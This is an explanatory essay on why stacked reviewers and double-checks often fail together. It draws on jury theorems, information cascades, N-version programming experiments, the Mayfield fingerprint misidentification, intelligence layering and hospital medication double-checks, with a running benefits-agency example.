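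Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. General George Crist wrote that the captain's air-defence adviser could have seen the climb by glancing at his own console. Crowe answered that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. He also doubted that the F-14 label changed the outcome, because the crew had already classed the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile" and would have treated it the same way without the label. If Crowe was right, the decisive premise was that an unidentified plane approaching from that airfield was hostile until proved otherwise. The crew had less than five minutes to establish that it was not hostile.

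### Which premises to test

Crowe's objection applies in an office too. A benefits claim depends on dozens of premises, and a caseworker who questioned them all would never finish. She has to choose by comparing cost with harm, as with the phone call about Novak's claim. A test is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the premise is false, *d* the chance that the test would reveal this, *h* the harm that finding out would prevent and *c* the cost of the test. Rereading Novak's file costs little, but *d* is close to zero because the file would look the same either way.

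The age of the data affects *p*. If 5% of claimants change jobs each year, the chance that a record of someone's employer is out of date after *t* years is 1 − 0.95^*t*, which is 5% after one year and 40% after ten. The same reasoning applies to records of what a building is used for, a central question in the Minab school strike of February 2026. But even a recent record may have been wrong from the start, as Novak's was.

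The harm depends on whether anyone can reverse the decision and on how many decisions share the premise. A false income limit would affect every claim, so the agency should check it centrally instead of relying on each caseworker. The table applies these considerations to Novak's claim.

| Premise | If it is false | Cheapest useful test | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse wages are Novak's | She loses her benefit and owes $3,000 | Compare the tax number on the payroll return with hers | Before every recovery |
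| She still earns $900 from her declared job | Her benefit may be slightly wrong | Ask for a recent payslip | When the figure is old or her income is near the limit |
| The income limit is $2,000 | The agency decides many claims wrongly | Look up the current rule | Once for the whole system, after each rule change |
| The file spells her employer's name correctly | Usually nothing | Phone the employer | Only if the spelling casts doubt on whose record it is |

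On the Vincennes, the plane's altitude was worth checking because it took only a glance and 290 lives depended on the decision. The plane's identity mattered at least as much, but the crew had no quick way to confirm it. The police in Dillon's case had far more time. The investigation record has no entries for the six months before the investigator requested a warrant, and Dillon's lawyers believe that the investigator never asked McDonald's for its mobile-order records or older footage of its regular customer.

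An institution can also make a test easier before anyone needs it. Fogarty recommended that the navy reconsider the design of the large screen so that it could display altitude. With that display, the captain could have checked for himself whether the plane was descending.

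## Why adding reviewers does not multiply the protection

An institution that cannot easily test a premise may add more reviewers instead. Suppose three reviewers check each recommendation in turn, each catches 80% of errors, and any one of them can stop a wrong decision. If their misses were independent, an error would get past all three only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose that 30% of the errors lie in a premise that none of the three can test from the file, as in Ruth Novak's case. All three reviewers miss every one of these. They each still catch 80% of the other errors, so the share they miss altogether is

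0.30 + 0.70 × 0.008 = 0.3056

or about 30.6%, which is 38 times the first figure. A fourth reviewer barely changes it.

| Reviewers | Errors missed if all misses are independent | Errors missed if 30% lie in an untestable premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 4% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 30.1% |

The fourth reviewer may even do more harm than good. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that each reviewer independently rejects 5% of the correct ones. In every 4,500 recommendations, the fourth reviewer then catches about one more error but rejects about 180 more correct recommendations. If she instead spent her time phoning employers and caught 80% of the premise errors that way, the share of errors missed would fall from 30.6% to 6.6%.

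A false premise that every reviewer takes from the same file is a common-cause error, which defeats several checks at once because they rely on the same source. Reviewers can also fail together because they see one another's verdicts or because similar training leads them to make the same mistakes.

### Juries that share the same evidence

The idea that more judges make a decision safer has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury that decides by majority vote. Each juror has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the jurors' votes are independent given the truth. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%. If each juror is right 80% of the time, the majority of a three-person jury is right 90% of the time, and the majority of an 11-person jury 99%.

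This is suspicious because it implies that a large enough jury could settle any case, however poor the evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, and a hundred more jurors would see it too.

Dietrich and List therefore changed the independence assumption in Condorcet's theorem, so that votes are independent given the evidence rather than given the truth. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and you learn that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". On Condorcet's assumption, those votes would not help you predict the eleventh. In a real trial, you would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong as well.

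Let *e* be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and *m* the probability that the majority reads the evidence as an ideal observer would. The majority can be right in two ways: it can read good evidence correctly or misread misleading evidence. So

probability of a correct verdict = *em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*)

If each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly, *m* approaches 1 as the jury grows, and the probability of a correct verdict approaches *e*. A larger jury is therefore more likely to reach the verdict that the evidence supports, but it can still be wrong as often as the evidence misleads.

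The table compares the two models. In the first, each juror votes correctly 80% of the time. In the second, each juror reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, but the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases.

| Jurors | Condorcet: majority right | Shared evidence: majority right | Majority right when the shared evidence misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% | 10% |
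| 11 | 99% | 89% | 1% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 90% | Almost 0% |

The last column shows that extra jurors make a wrong answer more likely when the evidence misleads. A single juror might get the right answer by misreading the file, but a large group almost never does. Training has the same effect, because it also makes people more likely to reach the conclusion the evidence supports.

Reviewers can also be unanimous and wrong. In the earlier example, 40 of the 60 flagged claims involved a hidden job and 20 involved another person's wages. If the files look alike, every competent reader will conclude that all 60 claimants are hiding a job. The chance that a particular claimant is hiding one is then two in three, whether one caseworker or a hundred reach that conclusion. Dietrich and List draw the same conclusion about criminal trials. If the court requires 95% certainty and the evidence can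 support only 90%, even a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors could not justify a conviction.

Their model fits courts well because jurors may use only the evidence presented in court. It fits an office less exactly, because a caseworker can usually ask for more evidence. An agency can therefore raise *e* by obtaining better evidence.

### Information cascades

Dietrich and List point out that earlier models had already allowed some jurors to influence others. In those models, a correct majority verdict still became nearly certain as the jury grew, only more slowly, as long as the votes were not too closely correlated. But if people decide one after another and see the earlier verdicts, their own information can stop affecting the outcome altogether.

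*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also has a private hint, all equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 hints favour B. The person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers his hint from his choice, and it cancels out her own hint for B, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have chosen A with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people go to A, even though their combined hints show that B is almost certainly better.

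*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "informational cascade". A cascade starts when someone's best choice, after seeing what others did, no longer depends on her own information. This can happen even if nobody is biased, lazy or afraid to disagree.

Suppose five reviewers consider a claim like Novak's in turn. At first, the two explanations, a hidden job and a mixed-up record, are equally likely. Each reviewer phones a different person who knows the claimant and gets a clue that is right two times in three. She sees the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. If she finds the two explanations equally likely, she follows her own clue.

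A clue that is right two times in three doubles the odds of the explanation it favours. The first reviewer follows her clue. If the second reviewer's clue disagrees, the odds return to even, and under the tie rule she follows her own clue. The first two verdicts therefore reveal the first two clues. The table shows what happens if both clues wrongly point to a hidden job.

| Reviewer | Her own clue | Earlier verdicts | Odds of a hidden job | Her verdict |
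|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden job | None | 2 to 1 | Stop the benefit |
| 2 | Hidden job | 1 stop | 4 to 1 | Stop |
| 3 | Mix-up | 2 stops | 2 to 1 | Stop |
| 4 | Mix-up | 3 stops | 2 to 1 | Stop |
| 5 | Mix-up | 4 stops | 2 to 1 | Stop |

The third reviewer has good reason to ignore her clue, because two clues against one leave a 67% chance of a hidden job. But she would have said "stop" whatever her clue was, so her verdict gives the fourth reviewer no new information. The supervisor who receives the file sees five people in agreement, but their verdicts rest on only two phone calls. Taken together, all five calls make a mix-up twice as likely as a hidden job.

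The first two clues are both right four times in nine and both wrong once in nine. The rest of the time they conflict, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. A long line of reviewers therefore settles on the wrong verdict 20% of the time. One reviewer alone is wrong 33% of the time, so each person gains by following the others. But if 101 reviewers voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

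These numbers depend on what a person does when they find the odds even. If they toss a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assume, the second verdict is less informative and the line settles on the wrong answer about 29% of the time.

A decision aid can start a cascade with the first reviewer. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time and every reviewer sees its recommendation to approve. Its odds of 19 to 1 outweigh any one clue, so the first reviewer approves regardless of what her phone call suggests, and so does everyone after her. Five contrary clues together would outweigh the aid by 32 to 19, but each reviewer knows only her own clue, so she reasonably defers to the more accurate source. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement, in which up to eleven people judge a news item in turn with the help of an AI credibility rating. In its model, people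 who arrive after a cascade has formed add no independent evidence.

### Do people really behave this way?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory experiment published in 1997, using clues of the same strength as in the example. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one marked *a* and two marked *b*. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Six participants took turns looking privately at one ball, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought had been chosen. They earned money for a correct answer. A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some cascades settled on the wrong urn.

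Later research suggests that people follow others less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments. Participants who would have done better to go against their own clue usually kept to it. On average, participants abandoned their clue only when the odds against it were higher than 2 to 1. The third reviewer in the table faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so by this estimate she could either keep or abandon her own clue.

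Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that Weizsäcker's analysis in that paper exaggerates people's stubbornness. They used the true figures for the accuracy of the clues, which the experimenters had told participants, whereas Weizsäcker had estimated them from the data. Across 30,683 decisions, they found that participants went against their own clue in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and followed it in 92% of the cases where they should have. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reviews later experiments and adds that people overweight their own information only when it conflicts with other people's choices.

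This stubbornness hurts the person who shows it but helps everyone after her. If the third reviewer sometimes follows her own clue against two earlier verdicts, the fourth can learn something from her verdict. Banerjee makes the same point about the restaurants. If the second person had followed her own hint, the third and everyone after would have gone to B.

Reviewers in offices could do better or worse than people in laboratory experiments. They can often explain their verdicts, which lets a colleague judge the evidence for herself. But nobody tells them exactly how accurate their colleagues are, and a junior caseworker may hesitate to contradict a manager even when she thinks the manager is probably wrong. In forensic work, Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2021), in *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis*, calculated that small early biases can compound into large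 ones by the final verdict.

According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, a cascade does not become better founded as more people join it, so a little new evidence can break it. An institution can supply that evidence. Suppose that after a hundred "stop" verdicts the agency shows everyone one more clue, as reliable as a phone call, that points to a mix-up. This halves the odds of a hidden job from 4:1 to 2:1. For the next reviewer whose own call suggests a mix-up, the odds are now even, and she follows her call and votes to continue the benefit.

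### Programs that failed together

People can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's work and with nothing false in their materials. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers expected the combination to be far more reliable than any single version, for the same reason that three reviewers seem to miss only 0.8% of errors.

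Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They gave all the students the same specification, which had been corrected after an earlier experiment, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

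Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For instance, more than one student forgot to check for one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think that the specification caused any of the shared faults. They also could not attribute the faults to one university's teaching, because every shared fault they had examined by then involved programs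 from both universities. The student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

Similar training may explain why failures coincide. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) says that programmers who share a training background or reference materials tend to misinterpret a problem in the same way. Another explanation, from Knight and Leveson, is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, but either would be enough on its own.

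The same thing can happen with reviewers who never meet. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easy errors and 35% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. She misses 20% overall, as in the first calculation. But three reviewers together miss 0.05³ = 0.01% of the easy errors and 0.35³ = 4.3% of the hard ones, or about 2.1% overall instead of 0.8%. For two reviewers, the general rule is

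share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate from error to error

Unless every error is equally hard to catch, two reviewers working separately will miss the same errors more often than you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment does have limits. Most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. The researchers also counted two programs as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers, though a computer comparing the answers could have detected some of those failures. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the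 theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Les Hatton later showed that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated.

People are asking this question again now that AI systems write and check so much code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests whether programs from twelve language models fail on the same inputs. The answer is also relevant to using one AI system to review another.

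### Matching the remedy to the cause

Different things can cause reviewers to miss the same errors, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. An institution therefore needs to know the cause before it changes the review.

| Why reviewers fail together | Example at the benefits agency | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share the same evidence | Two caseworkers read a file that contains another woman's wages | Evidence from another source, such as the original payroll return | Hiding the first caseworker's verdict from the second |
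| They see earlier verdicts | A caseworker suspects a mix-up but defers to two colleagues | Each reviewer records a judgement before seeing the others' | Adding more reviewers at the end of the line |
| They have similar training or methods | Every caseworker checks the income and nobody compares the addresses | Giving reviewers different checks to do | Keeping the reviewers apart |

When reviewers share the same evidence, a new source helps only if it is independent of the old one. A printout of Novak's wages from another department does not help if that department copied the figures from her file. The layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues recommend draw on different information.

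Hiding reviewers' verdicts from one another is a remedy that follows directly from the cascade models. Banerjee notes that people who did not yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. The agency would lose little, since it can reveal all the verdicts once the first few reviewers have recorded theirs. It can also pass on each reviewer's findings along with her verdict. In the example with five phone calls, a note of each call's result would have shown the fifth reviewer that three of the five pointed to a mix-up.

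The order of reviewers also matters. If the best-informed person decides first, the others have good reason to follow her, and the group loses their information. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest the group may do better if she goes last, because she is the most likely to trust her own information and break a mistaken cascade. This favours having a senior reviewer sign after her juniors, provided she examines the case herself.

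It is harder to keep reviewers from using similar methods, because choosing different people may not be enough. Knight and Leveson's programmers included graduates in astronomy, biology and management science, and they still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware engineers, who work out how several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs different. A benefits agency could similarly collect the errors that two or more reviewers missed, look for what the errors had in common, and assign one reviewer to check for it. If many involved mixed-up records, that reviewer could start each case by comparing names, addresses and tax numbers, and leave the income calculation to someone else.

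A check is independent when the reviewer cannot see the earlier conclusion and, where possible, works from different evidence. Agencies can easily hide the conclusion but neglect to provide different evidence. Suppose Novak's case reaches the supervisor who countersigns large recoveries, without the caseworker's verdict attached. If she has only the same file, she will probably add up the same wages and reach the same decision. With the original payroll return, she would have a good chance of noticing that the tax number belongs to someone else, even if she could see the caseworker's approval.

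## What happens when a reviewer sees an earlier conclusion

A supervisor who countersigns a decision usually sees the caseworker's verdict before she opens the file. If that verdict sways her own judgement, her review adds little protection against errors. Researchers and official investigators have looked for this effect in aviation, forensic science, intelligence and medicine. Some fields have controlled experiments, while others have little more than case histories.

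### Two people and one automated aid

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka asked whether a second person protects against automation bias. Her team reused the flight simulation from the 1999 experiment but put the aid's 12 failures in four flights instead of eight. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, and was also given 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

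The students flew alone or in pairs. On average, a crew missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce (31%) and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions (54%). A second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

If the two students had watched independently, and either could have prevented an error, the pairs should have done far better. Two people who each independently miss 31% of events will both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 out of six. The experiment could have failed to detect a small benefit from the second person, but it would probably have detected one that large.

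Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group, may be one reason. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The multiplication problems may also have distracted the co-pilots. Because both students could see the aid's messages, one wrong instruction could mislead them both.

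The pilot and co-pilot watched the screen at the same time, so neither was reviewing a decision the other had already made. The experiment shows that two people can fail together when they use the same aid, but it doesn't show what happens when one person checks another's conclusion. A parallel NASA study found that crews of professional pilots made these errors too, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

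### Bias cascades and bias snowballs

*The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) defines a bias cascade in forensic science as irrelevant information passing from one stage of an investigation to a later one and influencing the work there. In some places, for instance, the people who collect evidence at a crime scene also analyse it in the laboratory. Someone who heard at the scene that the police suspected a neighbour might then examine a blurred fingerprint with the neighbour in mind. A bias cascade is different from an information cascade, which can happen even if nobody is biased.

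In a bias snowball, separate pieces of evidence influence one another, and the bias grows as more of them are affected. Suppose an examiner is comparing a bite mark with a suspect's teeth and knows that DNA from the wound matched the suspect. If this makes her more likely to report a match, the court hears the DNA evidence twice, once directly and once through her opinion.

Suppose a DNA match multiplies the odds of guilt by 100, and a bite-mark match would double them if the examiner didn't know about the DNA. If she does know and follows the DNA result, her opinion adds no evidence, and the odds should rise only 100-fold. A jury that treats the two findings as independent will raise them 200-fold.

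Dror and colleagues presented the two effects as concepts and reported no new data. Dror (2025) applies them to the whole justice system in *Biased and Biasing*. He refers to the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which every safeguard has holes, but an error gets through only if the holes line up. That should rarely happen if the safeguards are independent, but those in the justice system are not, because police officers, forensic examiners and courts influence one another's conclusions.

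### The Mayfield case

The case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, shows in unusual detail how several experts came to accept a false fingerprint match. On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose laboratory identified it as Mayfield's on 19 March. The FBI put him under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and Mayfield was released the next day. These dates come from *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General, the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog.

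The mistake began with a computer search. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features of the Madrid print, such as points where a ridge ends or splits in two. He then searched databases that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield's print ranked fourth.

The watchdog found in its chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* that as many as ten features were arranged similarly on Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. This is extremely unusual for two people, but searching a huge database makes such a coincidence much easier to find, as it does in facial recognition.

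Green then let Mayfield's print influence how he read the Madrid print. He changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked before the search. He changed the feature type for four of those five, as the table shows.

| Feature | Green's first reading | His reading after seeing Mayfield's print | Daoud's actual print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge splits |
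| 5 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge ends |
| 12 | Ridge splits | Ridge ends | Ridge splits |
| 13 | Ridge ends | Ridge splits | Ridge ends |

He moved another feature by one ridge, although he had first placed it correctly. So four of his five original readings were correct, and he changed them to fit the wrong man's print. He also counted five features that Daoud's finger does not have, which raised the number of apparent similarities from 10 to 15. The Office of the Inspector General called this circular reasoning.

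Three more examiners accepted the match. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified it knowing that Green had already declared it. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, reviewed the two men's results without repeating the full examination, and later said his high regard for them had biased him. After the arrest, Kenneth Moses, whom the court had appointed to review the evidence independently, also agreed.

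Investigators disagreed about how much the earlier conclusions had influenced the later ones. An international panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI concluded that knowing Green's opinion had "tainted" the later examinations. The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had contributed to the mistake. Massey had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints rather than rely on a digital copy, and several examiners said that a colleague's opinion would not have swayed him. The office also gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, had reached the same conclusion. But Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning.

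Moses's agreement suggests that an examiner could make this mistake without workplace pressure. It is weaker evidence that the earlier conclusion had no influence, because Moses knew the FBI's conclusion too. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He had just found eight matching features, more than he had ever seen in prints from different people. The resemblance alone might have persuaded him, but we can't know what he would have decided if he hadn't known the FBI's answer.

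Agreement was also normal in the unit. Wieners said that since taking charge in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been especially careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the verifiers may have been catching very few of their mistakes.

The next events look like a bias snowball. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match, although it had not found out why the Spanish police disagreed. By then the examiners had learned from the field investigation that Mayfield was a Muslim and, as a lawyer, had represented a convicted terrorist. FBI agents had looked into his life only because of the fingerprint,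 but their findings made the fingerprint seem more convincing.

Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The inspector general concluded that the facts about Mayfield's life had probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match, but that its faith in its own expertise and the resemblance between the prints mattered more.

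### Experiments with fingerprint examiners

Examiners often see information about a suspect that they do not need for comparing prints. Dror cites research in which fingerprint experts learned about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time. We cannot tell from the Mayfield case how often such knowledge changes a conclusion, but experiments can test whether it does.

In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron published a test of five experienced examiners. Each received a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told the examiner that the prints were from the Mayfield case and asked whether they matched. Only one examiner still said yes, three said no, and one could not decide.

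This suggests that a well-known earlier conclusion can lead experts to reject a correct match as well as to accept a wrong one. But the experiment was very small. Examiners also sometimes change their minds on a second look, and the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the old prints again without hearing the story.

A larger experiment, published by Dror, Kasey Wertheim and colleagues in 2012, tested how the computer's list of candidates influenced examiners. The researchers gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists, with 15 candidates in each, as part of their normal casework, and varied where in the list the true match appeared. Examiners were more likely to miss the match when it was lower down, and more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

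The researchers controlled the order, so this is much stronger evidence than the Mayfield case that an earlier result can change a later judgement. But the earlier result came from a computer, and a human colleague's opinion might have a larger or smaller effect.

An examiner has good reason to look most carefully at the top of the list, since the software puts the most similar prints there. But the ranking does harm if it leads her to apply a lower standard of proof to a candidate near the top, or to give up too early on those further down. Neither seems to explain Green's mistake well. Mayfield was only fourth on the list, and Green had searched for at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The inspector general therefore rejected the theory that too much faith in the software had misled the examiners.

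### Layering in intelligence

In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee reported on what the intelligence agencies had said about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. It found a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainty in them.

Suppose analysts think it 80% likely that a certain type of tanker truck at an Iraqi depot means chemical weapons are there. If the weapons are there, they think it 80% likely that the depot's traffic shows weapons moving to the army. If weapons are moving to the army, they think it 80% likely that Iraq has started making them again. The chance that all three judgements are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But if the analysts treat each judgement as a fact when they make the next, they will report an 80% chance that Iraq has restarted production. Iraq might have done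 so even if an earlier judgement was wrong, but then the trucks would not be good evidence of it.

These percentages are invented, but analysts did rely on tanker trucks. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that the agencies' belief in renewed chemical weapons production rested heavily on trucks in satellite images. Analysts thought activity at the suspected sites had increased. The commission noted that satellites had also begun photographing those sites more often, which could have produced the apparent increase. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of the kind the agencies had described.

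Editing removed some of the uncertainty. The agencies' classified assessment of October 2002 introduced its main conclusion about Iraq's weapons programmes with "We judge that". The public version left those words out and so presented an opinion as fact. The Senate committee criticised the agencies for such changes.

The committee could compare the documents side by side, so the evidence that caveats disappeared is strong. It is harder to say how much layering contributed to the wrong conclusion. Most analysts already assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and that assumption could have misled them separately at every step. The inquiry also began with a known failure, and to measure the danger of layering, researchers would need to know how often assessments built the same way turn out right.

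An office can lose uncertainty more simply, because many records have no place to note it. The clerk who handled Ruth Novak's file might have been only fairly sure that the warehouse's payroll return belonged there. Once she entered it, the file showed $2,300 a month, as it would have if she had been certain.

### Diagnostic momentum

Doctors have a similar concept called diagnostic momentum. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who studies diagnostic errors, described it in 2003 as the way a diagnostic label gets harder to remove as it passes from person to person. People come to treat a possible diagnosis as certain and stop considering alternatives.

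A paramedic might write "anxiety?" in the notes of a breathless patient. A nurse copies the word without the question mark. The doctor then asks the patient about stress at work and does not look for a blood clot in her lungs. Nobody has added any evidence of anxiety, but the diagnosis looks more certain each time someone repeats it.

The evidence for diagnostic momentum comes largely from reviews of individual cases. These reviews can trace a wrong diagnosis through a patient's notes, but they usually start with a patient who was harmed. They leave out the many patients whose first diagnosis was right and who were treated sooner because the next doctor accepted it. Case reviews therefore cannot show whether passing on a provisional diagnosis does more harm than good.

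### Primed and independent double-checks

The evidence is better for second checks of medicines, because researchers can watch them. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent double-check, each nurse separately checks the prescription, the dose and the patient's identity. In a primed double-check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying, "This is five millilitres for bed four, can you check it?"

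In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observations with patients' records. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 3,296 of these (92.5%) and an independent check on only 36 (1%). They did an incomplete double-check or none on the other 231.

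Where the hospital required a double-check, doing one was not significantly associated with errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nearly all of these checks were primed, so this result gives reason to doubt that primed checks do much good. The study included only 36 independent checks, which is too few to tell whether they work better.

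Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for the rest. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd may get a more careful check than one who needs a second signature. But Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, so the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general. The average double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, so ineffective checks take a lot of time from other work.

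*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, suggests why nurses use primed checks. The rules required two signatures, but the wards were short of time and staff. Some nurses also thought a full second check of a familiar medicine was unnecessary. One explained that the dose had not changed in three shifts and said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". If Wednesday's nurse had misread the prescription, nurses on later shifts would start from the same error. Hospital records may not reveal this, because a record of a completed double-check does not show that the nurses checked independently, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out.

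A nurse can check the step that contains an error and still miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could have stopped before the medicine reached the simulated patient. The checks stopped none of them, and in 14 cases the nurses checked the step that contained the error but accepted it as correct.

Independent checks have had mixed results. In a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, independent double-checks caught 78% of planted errors, while single nurses caught 66%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, a pair should have caught about 89%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited. Less experienced nurses caught 73% of errors alone and 67% with an independent double-check, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did worse as the first of two checkers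 than when checking alone, which suggests they tried less hard because a colleague would check after them.

Hiding the first nurse's answer does not prevent social loafing, since the nurses still know that someone else is checking. None of these studies tested the same kind of check with and without knowledge of the first nurse's answer, so they do not settle whether that knowledge affects the check. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* examined 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking.

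### When a second reviewer does help

Reviewers who know an earlier conclusion sometimes overturn it. The Spanish police knew that the FBI had matched the Madrid print to Mayfield but reported a negative result five weeks before they matched it to Daoud. They worked in a different laboratory and had not committed themselves to the FBI's match. In the laboratory experiments on information cascades, people also often followed their own evidence when earlier choices went against it.

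Such reversals show that reviewers don't always agree with the first decision, but counting them isn't enough to judge how well a review works. A second reviewer who overturns 20 wrong decisions in a year may have caught nearly all the errors or only a small fraction of them. A count of zero, as in Wieners's unit, is just as hard to interpret without an independent estimate of how many mistakes the first examiners made.

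A second person can also improve results without working independently. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that nurses in a simulation detected more medication errors when two of them checked, although they still missed many.

The CHARMED trial in French emergency departments tested open discussion between doctors. At set times of day, one doctor briefly presented a patient's case to another, who then commented on it. ACEP Now's *Cross-Checking Between Emergency Physicians Reduces Adverse Events* reports that this cross-checking reduced medical errors. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, most of the improvement came from a fall in near misses.

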